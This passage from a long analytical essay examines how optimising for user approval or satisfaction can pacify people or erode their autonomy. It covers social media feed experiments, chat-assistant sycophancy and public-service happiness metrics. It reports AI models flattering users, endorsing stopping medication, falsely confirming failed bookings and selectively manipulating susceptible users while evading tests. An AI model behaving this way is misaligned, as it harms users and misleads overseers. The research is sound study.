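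The effect on people's freedom is harder to judge. Facebook made users less likely to come across political arguments or groups to join, while government agencies kept their reach during the early tests. Anyone could still search for politics or post about it, but an organiser's posts would have reached fewer people who weren't already looking. However, users complained more about misinformation, whereas a pacified population would complain less. The fall in charitable giving might mean that people had become less involved in public causes, but it might equally mean that fundraisers reached fewer people or that donors had less money in 2022.

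Facebook ran controlled tests, so it could have settled the question of cause. It would have needed to compare people with the quieter feed to people with the ordinary one over some months, counting how many in each group voted, wrote to a representative, went to a meeting, signed a petition or joined a campaign. None of the accounts of this case includes such a comparison, and views, complaints and donations are poor substitutes for it. A useful study would also have told people what the feed was leaving out and asked if they wanted it back.

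The case therefore doesn't show whether Facebook pacified anyone, but it gives firmer evidence about non-domination. Within four years, one company reduced the politics in its users' feeds and then increased it, citing feedback both times. Stepanov and Gupta's account includes no figures for that feedback. Users could adjust a setting, but they couldn't check what other users had said or contest the decision.

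### What people on Twitter said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what a feed built on users' stated wishes would contain. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

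The tweets Twitter picked were angrier than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 each). Participants liked Twitter's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Engagement was evidently a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person had answered yes, indifferent or no, and kept the top ten. This stated-preference feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

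Most of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. A reader of such a feed would feel better and hear less criticism of the politicians she votes for, whom she is best placed to hold to account. She would be just as able to object to them but might have fewer reasons to do so.

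The study simulated a feed from a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Nobody used the feed, so the study can't show whether it would have changed anyone's views. With more to choose from, people might have welcomed civil posts by opponents. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, also seems to be a remedy. When the researchers tried this, hostility fell sharply and the feed showed readers no more of their own side than before. But that rule adds a value judgement that the users hadn't expressed.

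### Feeds that reduce hostility

The largest independent experiment of this kind took the opposite approach, choosing goals for society first and then checking whether users minded. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, had people install a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. The analysis covers 9,386 people, over six months spanning the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

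- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.
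- *Add News* inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

For the five combined, affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a warmth scale from 0 to 100, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the recent American trend. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32.

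Participants' reports of their experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers asked whether participants had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. They found no effect on wellbeing, which they measured with five standard questions about mood, energy and interest in daily life.

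A company that kept only changes that improved reported experience would have rejected the five rankers as a group. It would also have rejected *Add News* on its own, because it lowered experience by 0.068 standard deviations, even though it reduced polarisation by 0.044. Stray and colleagues suspect that experience fell because news is often unpleasant and people missed the posts it displaced. But *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation by almost as much, 0.042, with no statistically significant drop in experience.

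An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, had even more encouraging results. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed reduced the influence of the most prolific and extreme posters. Its users saw less toxic content than those with an engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying the platform more. Users can evidently report a better or worse experience with a calmer feed, depending on how the designers make it calmer.

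### Is less polarisation a kind of pacification?

A ranker that makes people less hostile might also make them less willing to fight for anything. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not eliminate conflict or impose consensus. They draw on work in conflict resolution and on agonistic democratic theory, which holds that open disagreement between opponents is a healthy part of politics. In line with this aim, they measured dislike of the other party, empathy with it and support for political violence, and did not count agreement as a success.

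This is a good answer about the aim, since someone can stop despising her opponents and still campaign against them just as hard. But it doesn't settle what the effect would be. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* downranks moral outrage, among other things, and people who have suffered an injustice often express it as outrage. *Diverse Approval* favours posts that appeal to the average member of both parties, so a complaint by a small group that neither party cares about would rank low. And people who feel cooler towards their own party may be less inclined to work for it.

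As one direct check, the experiment embedded questions in the feeds asking participants how interested they had been in politics over the previous two weeks. The rankers had no detectable effect on the answers, but few people responded, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of interest.

### Leaving altogether

Questions in a feed reach only the people still using it. Those people can tell a company which video they prefer, but not whether they would be better off without the app. To find that out, researchers have paid people to stop using social media. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people induced to give it up don't seem less happy, and some seem happier.

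*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow, reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to deactivate Facebook in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated it reported somewhat higher wellbeing and knew less about the news than those who stayed on. A larger follow-up published in 2025 again found that deactivation improved people's emotional state.

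A company that cared as much about its users' wellbeing as about retention would have to consider advising some of them to leave. But the fall in news knowledge is a reason not to judge the outcome by wellbeing alone. People felt better but were less able to follow what their government was doing, a few weeks before they could vote on it. They had agreed to the change and could reverse it by logging back in. A feed that dropped the news could have a similar effect on people who had not agreed to the change and did not know that anything was missing.

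## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Training a chat assistant on people's approval can change its tone, its advice and how readily it disagrees, because the assistant writes its own replies, whereas a social media feed mostly chooses among posts that other people have written. People also tell assistants a lot about themselves, which makes it easier for an assistant to tell each person what they want to hear.

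### How ratings become a training signal

A company begins with a language model that has learned to predict text. It shows people two replies to the same message and asks which they prefer. Training involves far more replies than people could ever compare, so engineers use the answers to train a second model, called a preference model, which gives any reply a score. In the most common version, the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> of two replies determine how likely a person is to prefer A:

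P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If replies A and B have equal scores, the preference model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Software adjusts the preference model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as well as possible. The assistant then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant differs too much from the model they started with, which limits how much training can change the assistant to raise its score.

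Companies can also train on the cruder ratings users give when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In both cases the assistant learns to write what people approve of soon after reading it. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with them, those replies score higher even when the rater is wrong. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy.

Companies now also train assistants on text generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that an assistant is likely to influence a user's preferences more over a long relationship, though most research on how people respond to AI covers a single session. They cite a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to,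 and felt powerless to stop. The blogger could still have honestly given every conversation a high rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

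In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

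OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so the company went with the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

This is the company's own diagnosis. It had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks. But the company did release a harmful version partly because users approved of it. The flattery was too obvious and too brief to pacify many people. Plenty of users objected, though fewer would have complained about an assistant that flattered only those who enjoyed it.

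### Learning whom to manipulate

An experiment published a few months earlier had produced such an assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The simulated users wanted emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky behaviour or answers to political questions.

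The trained assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking system had failed. It encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a hard week. When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, it learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate only the users who are susceptible to it. Suppose manipulation raises a susceptible user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while manipulating only the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. Training therefore favours telling the two groups apart, as long as users' messages reveal which group they belong to. The company would hardly notice the change in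 its average rating, and an auditor who read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of missing every susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and having another model filter out bad conversations. Both remedies helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the problem.

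The users were simulated, and the researchers made some of them much easier to manipulate than most people are. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, later found the same tendency in models trained to win over simulated voters, where a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The best evidence with human judges is from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Training on approval made a model's answers more convincing to people checking them under a time limit, but no more likely to be correct. Evidently, people can unknowingly reward an assistant for persuading them.

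### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm to autonomy in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models instead of human readers. A small model discarded conversations where such harm was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

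They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above conservation when she otherwise wouldn't. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time.

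The definition covers autonomy but not option freedom. Even a prisoner can count as empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values within it. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see clearly or to live by her values, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. The study would therefore find no disempowerment in a population that kept its judgement but had fewer and fewer alternatives.

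Someone's deeper values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They compare this to a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates a similar potential even if the doctor never misuses it.

The table combines the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study with approval results from a separate sample of conversations that users had rated.

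| Kind of potential | What the assistant does in severe cases | Severe | Moderate | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where users seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | Acts as the user's moral authority | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | Above average | Below average |
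| Action distortion | Makes many of the user's decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at the rate found for reality distortion, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for it. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

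In some of the worst conversations, Claude assured people that family members or intelligence services were conspiring against them, treating coincidences and technical glitches as proof. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Some users had it write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. A few people asked it whether to shower or eat first.

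The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been affected. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret something don't usually return to tell the assistant.

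Errors by the rating model could bias the figures in the other direction. Its ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Severe reality distortion is so rare that if the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would account for about two thirds of the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise and expect rates to differ for other companies' assistants.

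The users in these conversations mostly asked Claude what to say, whether they were in the wrong or what to do next, and they seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliges. Sharma and colleagues allow that the approval results may reflect a robust desire to defer. On their definition, deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that clash with the person's values. Someone who hates writing, for example, may get a good apology from Claude without being disempowered. The researchers are more concerned about people who keep coming back for instructions and end up in circumstances that reflect the assistant's choices more than their own. If enough people did this, it could contribute to the gradual loss of influence over institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

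### Why disempowering conversations get good ratings

The approval results come from more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, and the pattern held across topics. A company that trained on these ratings alone could therefore make such conversations more common.

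Approval fell well below average where users appeared to have made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values. This drop is less useful as a warning sign than it looks, because it is partly built into the method. The rating model identified these cases by signs such as regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Users who had taken on distorted beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They hadn't noticed anything wrong, so asking them for more feedback would not have helped.

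People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. The data also can't show how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, including within the riskiest topics, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Users may also leave fewer ratings about ordinary failures as models make fewer basic mistakes, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of those rated.

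A further test suggests that a modern preference model is less misleading than raw clicks. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over someone's judgement and collected 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of candidates, to imitate increasingly hard optimisation. Anthropic had trained the model to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. Disempowering replies became neither much more common nor much rarer as the sets grew, so the model didn't reward them but offered little protection against them. The software that labelled the replies was unreliable, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

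In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. To compare different replies to the same kind of problem, they then ran two experiments that randomly assigned a total of 1,604 participants to flattering or more critical replies about a personal conflict. In one of the experiments, participants discussed a real dispute from their own lives in a live chat.

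Flattering replies left people more convinced that they were right (by about 25% in the live chats) and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by about 10%). Participants still rated the flattering replies higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Because the replies were randomly assigned, the results show that flattery increased both approval and harm. Part of the harm falls on the other party to the quarrel, who never rated the conversation. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so they can't show how many friendships suffered.

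### Following advice, and going without it

Approval might still be a decent target if people who like an assistant's advice end up better off for taking it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In a trial with 2,302 people, participants spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked with it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but they reported no lasting gain in wellbeing over the comparison group.

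The advice was rarely unsafe, so this isn't a case of manipulation. But three quarters is a lot of influence for one short conversation with no detectable benefit to wellbeing. If an assistant's advice were slightly skewed, for example towards putting up with a bad landlord, a large share of people might act on it, and a wellbeing survey might well show no change.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues describe a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. These assignments had mixed and mostly small effects. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less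 sociable with other people, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness could have been either a cause or a result of heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

The same doubt applies to chatbots built for companionship. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, covers a study of Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues. Users who turned to chatbots for company reported lower wellbeing, especially if they chatted often and shared a lot about themselves. But people who lack company are also the most likely to look for it in an app, which may explain part of the link.

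A randomised trial of everyday AI use comes closer to settling the question of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI mainly to get things done rather than for company. Compared with those who stopped for one day, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

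Participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to an assistant. Someone who asks a colleague how to word a letter may get a worse letter but also have a conversation. A user who asks an assistant instead has no reason to think of the missed conversation, so neither a thumbs-up nor a rating of the letter reflects it. The effect on loneliness was small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and people knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. But the difference was still there two weeks after they went back to using AI and was, if anything, larger.

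### What a life satisfaction score would have missed

*Wellbeing and AI use*, published by Anthropic in December 2026, is the study that best shows how measures can diverge. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about their life satisfaction, their sense of capability, how well they knew their own minds and their relationships with other people. It also used an AI interviewer to interview them, and compared their answers with records of how they used Claude.

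Three of the four measures showed no significant change over the six months. Only the sense of capability fell, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) from the Chinese news site Huxiu. Agreement with a statement about building new skills and knowledge fell the most, by 0.12 points. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly than before.

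A company that tracked only life satisfaction would have concluded that nothing had happened to these people. It would have missed the fall in capability and two changes that bear more directly on freedom. Users became significantly less likely to say that they controlled how often and how much they used AI, and significantly less likely to say that using it was a choice they had thought about. Both statements belong to a wider measure of how deliberately people use AI, which didn't change significantly overall.

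Deliberate use went with higher wellbeing, while time spent on Claude's ordinary chat service, days active and number of conversations were almost unrelated to it. Deliberate use had a correlation of 0.36 with knowing one's own mind, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Squaring these correlations shows that it can account for about 13% of the differences between people in knowing their own mind, but only 3% of those in life satisfaction. If the same correlations held for changes over time, people could slip from deliberate to habitual use with little change in their life satisfaction scores. In March, 38% already said they sometimes turned to AI from habit.

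Even the capability score may miss some losses of skill. Of the 535 people whom Anthropic interviewed about their skills, 80% said they had improved or gained a skill, and 15% said that one had got worse. Among descriptions of new skills, 69% involved relying on AI. Yet people who had handed a skill over to AI or let one decline did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may be starting to count what they can do with AI as part of their own capability. Someone who can no longer write code alone may sincerely rate herself as capable, and notice the loss only if the price of the AI goes up or she wants to stop using it.

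Young people seem to have fared worst. A quarter of interviewees aged 18 to 24 mentioned a skill that had declined, against 7% of those aged 45 or over. Huxiu reports that the youngest group's capability score fell by 0.27, three times the average. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), on Ifeng, another Chinese site, gives 0.27 as the fall for the single statement about new skills. Huxiu's version fits the other figures better, since the average fall in the whole score was 0.09.

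None of this shows that Claude caused the decline. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and it didn't test anyone's skills. Many young people also start a new school or job in September, which can make anyone feel less competent. Only 28% of the original respondents took part in both surveys, and they may not be typical of the rest. Ifeng also reports that people who increased their use of Claude came to feel slightly more capable, whereas one might expect them to have lost the most confidence if using Claude eroded it.

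The link with deliberate use is just as hard to interpret. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) explains that the study can't show whether the way people use AI affects their wellbeing, whether their wellbeing affects how they use it, or whether something else affects both. A person who knows what she wants may find it easier to decide when to open an app. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything, and the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened when Anthropic allowed for this. A trial that randomly assigned people to use an assistant more or less deliberately, and tested their skills without it, could answer both questions.

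### What the companies say they are aiming for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their assistants should behave, and both documents reject approval as the final goal. The constitution that Askell and colleagues wrote for Claude in January 2026 tells it not to flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people come back because the friend adds something to their lives. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find support elsewhere. As a test for manipulation, the constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

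Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT likewise should not be sycophantic. It should support people's ties to the wider world, even if they regard it as a companion, and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI also commits not to let its models be used to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. The last of these commitments comes close to ruling out pacification, though the document gives no way to measure it.

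A company's stated aims can change what it measures. Anthropic says it tracks sycophancy because telling people what they want to hear may harm their long-term wellbeing. In the spring of 2026, according to Huxiu, Claude gave clearly sycophantic replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. By September, the rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. Much of the gap in the spring arose because women more often used Claude for emotional matters. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to its own work. But it also says that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because people can hand over their judgement to an assistant that never flatters them, and because Anthropic's safeguards mostly check one exchange at a time.

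The company announced a further study of young adults when it published the wellbeing study in December. It is also building a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want it to treat them, which Claude will remember (Europa Press reports both plans). A user could ask Claude to make her attempt a task before it helps, or to stop answering questions about her relationship. The feature lets users make these choices before a conversation begins, whereas a thumbs-up only lets them react to a reply they have just enjoyed. The feature will be least useful to people who no longer want to manage without the assistant, because they are unlikely to ask for less of it.

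## Satisfaction targets in public services and health care

Governments, hospitals and care homes pursued satisfaction or calm long before companies trained chat assistants on approval. In most cases, officials, managers and nurses did the optimising without AI. These cases are still evidence about the targets, because software trained to raise the same scores could use the same shortcuts, and probably find them faster.

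### Dubai's Happiness Meter

People who have just used a government service in Dubai can rate it by choosing a smiling, straight or sad face. Dubai's ruler launched this Happiness Meter in 2015, and within a year it was on kiosks at 328 locations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid*. In 2018 it collected 8 million votes from customers of 43 public bodies and 129 companies. The city scored 90%, and Smart Dubai (2019), the agency in charge, set a target of 95% by 2021.

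Departments compete for these scores. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid Approves Happiness Meter and Honors Leading Government Bodies* (2016) reports that the ruler honoured Dubai Customs for coming first. The government also runs an older annual survey. Dubai Media Incorporated's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews results of 2019 Government of Dubai Customer Happiness* reports that after the 2019 round, the crown prince congratulated the top three bodies, said the goal was 100%, and gave those below average two weeks to submit improvement plans. Some departments will nearly always be below average, even if they all do well.

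The kiosks and the survey give rather different pictures of the same departments.

| Public body | Happiness Meter, 2018 | Survey of 24,000 people, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai Customs | 97.5% | 81.8% |
| Electricity and Water Authority | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Roads and Transport Authority | 84% | 89.3% |
| Land Department | 81.7% | 79.6% |

Dubai Customs had the best meter score of any public body that Smart Dubai listed, but a year later it was among the four worst in the survey. Its service may have got worse in between, and the two scores use different methods. Still, a tap on a kiosk is very weak evidence of satisfaction, and people may answer differently when the official who served them is standing nearby. Smart Dubai also says that 30% of the index came from the "rate of interactions" with the meter on websites and apps. Taken literally, that rewards a department for how many people respond,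 regardless of their answers.

The meter has probably done some good. It helped departments find and fix problems quickly, according to *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter in Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, a case study by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The survey's results have also improved, from an average of 85.2% in 2019 to a record in 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves results of Dubai Government Customer*. Neither source compares Dubai with a similar city that had no such scheme, so it's hard to say how much of the rise came from better service.

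We can also learn very little about freedom from the scores. The electricity and water authority, DEWA, scored 98.9% on the instant version of the index in 2025. Households in Dubai can't switch to another supplier, and residents can't vote out the government that owns DEWA. They may well be delighted with the service, but they would have no alternative if they weren't. The Public Prosecution had the lowest score in the 2019 survey, 77.8%, but it's not obvious that a prosecutor should aim for 100%.

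### Cameras that read customers' faces

Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) used AI to score customers' moods without asking them anything. RTA's *Using AI-powered cameras to measure customers' happiness index* (2019) reports that cameras at four service centres scanned the faces of 26,476 people in six months. Software compared each person's expression before and after the transaction. If a centre's score fell below a set level, the software sent managers a text or email, and they decided how to respond. Scores ranged from 85.6% to 92.8%.

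The authority's explanation of the scores is confusing. An executive director cautioned that changes in the index did not come from the quality or speed of the service, because a customer might look unhappy for personal reasons, but he also said that the index was associated with the level of service and encouraged competition between centres. If the caution is right, the centres were competing over something they mostly didn't control. In the 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements alone are not a reliable guide to what a person feels, which is a more general reason to doubt the scores.

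A camera scores everyone who comes in, including people who would have walked past a kiosk without voting. Dubai Media Office's *RTA uses artificial intelligence to monitor customers compliance with wearing masks* describes how the authority adapted the same cameras in 2020 to check whether visitors were wearing masks. The checks were a reasonable precaution in a pandemic, but they also show how easily a system for measuring satisfaction can be turned into one for checking compliance.

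### People who never reach the survey

Welfare agencies commonly survey claimants after a visit, call or online chat. These surveys miss people who gave up before finishing a claim and people who never started one because they thought they had no chance.

In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by about 10%, and the number of people receiving benefits fell by about 16%. The declines were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. Neither a satisfaction target nor an AI system prompted the closures. But a satisfaction survey of people who had completed a claim would have missed most of those who lost out, and its scores might even have risen, since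 the remaining applicants were presumably better at dealing with the agency.

A chatbot could have the same effect by making a claim sound hopeless, as in the benefits office example. No published evaluation appears to have tested whether a welfare agency's chatbot gets good ratings while fewer eligible people get paid. An agency could test this without much difficulty by introducing the chatbot in some districts before others, then comparing how many eligible people received the right amount, how many abandoned a claim, and how many appealed.

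### A price for life satisfaction

The British government uses a broader measure than satisfaction with a service. Its wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the low figure is meant to be consistent with what the government already pays for a year of life in good health, and the high figure comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

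Officials use the £13,000 figure to compare projects before the government funds them. If a trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person for each year the effect lasts. An effect of the same size that lasts six months is worth £1,300.

The guidance also works through a study of flooding for Anglian Water, a water company. Researchers matched flood records with answers to a national survey and estimated that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by 0.508 points over six months. The guidance converts this to a loss of about £145,000 per property. When researchers asked people about paying to reduce the risk of such a flood, the answers implied about £101,500. By the simple formula, one person's loss would be 0.508 × 0.5 × £13,000, or about £3,300. The guidance leaves the steps between that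 figure and £145,000 to the water company's report, so the method is less transparent than a single price suggests.

Small benefits to many people can outweigh a protection that few people use. Suppose a ministry can afford either better parks or an independent complaints office. The parks would raise the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.02 points for a year, which is 200 WELLBYs or £2.6 million. The complaints office would help 100 people a year by half a point each, which is 50 WELLBYs or £650,000. This calculation leaves out everyone whom officials treat better because a complaint is possible.

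Treasury guidance warns that life satisfaction data have difficulty capturing the value of things people don't use, and are unlikely to register small changes in risk. Most people who have a right of appeal don't use it, and it changes their risk only slightly. The current rules, in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), also tell officials to weigh benefits they can't price, and not to choose a project on any single summary number. A ministry that followed these rules could still choose the complaints office.

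No AI system optimises WELLBYs for the Treasury, and the Treasury's method is harder to exploit than Dubai's. Officials estimate a project's value from how similar changes affected people in the past, so a department can't raise the estimate by persuading the public to expect less, though it could pick whichever study found the biggest effect. If the government began paying departments or contractors by the life satisfaction of the people they serve, they could earn more by lowering those people's expectations.

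When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its 2021 wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised a meeting with a minister but no revision, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). The government had meanwhile paid for research to put money values on a set of social and community benefits, under a £75,300 contract listed on Contracts Finder (2026). If services such as complaints offices also had money values, it would be easier to justify funding them when they compete with parks.

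### Pain scores and hospital payments

Since 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has held back part of its payments to hospitals and returned more to those that score well on a set of measures, including a patient survey. *Virtual reality for management of pain in hospitalized patients* reproduces two of the survey's questions. One was "During this hospital stay, how often was your pain well controlled?" and the other asked how often staff did everything they could to help with the pain.

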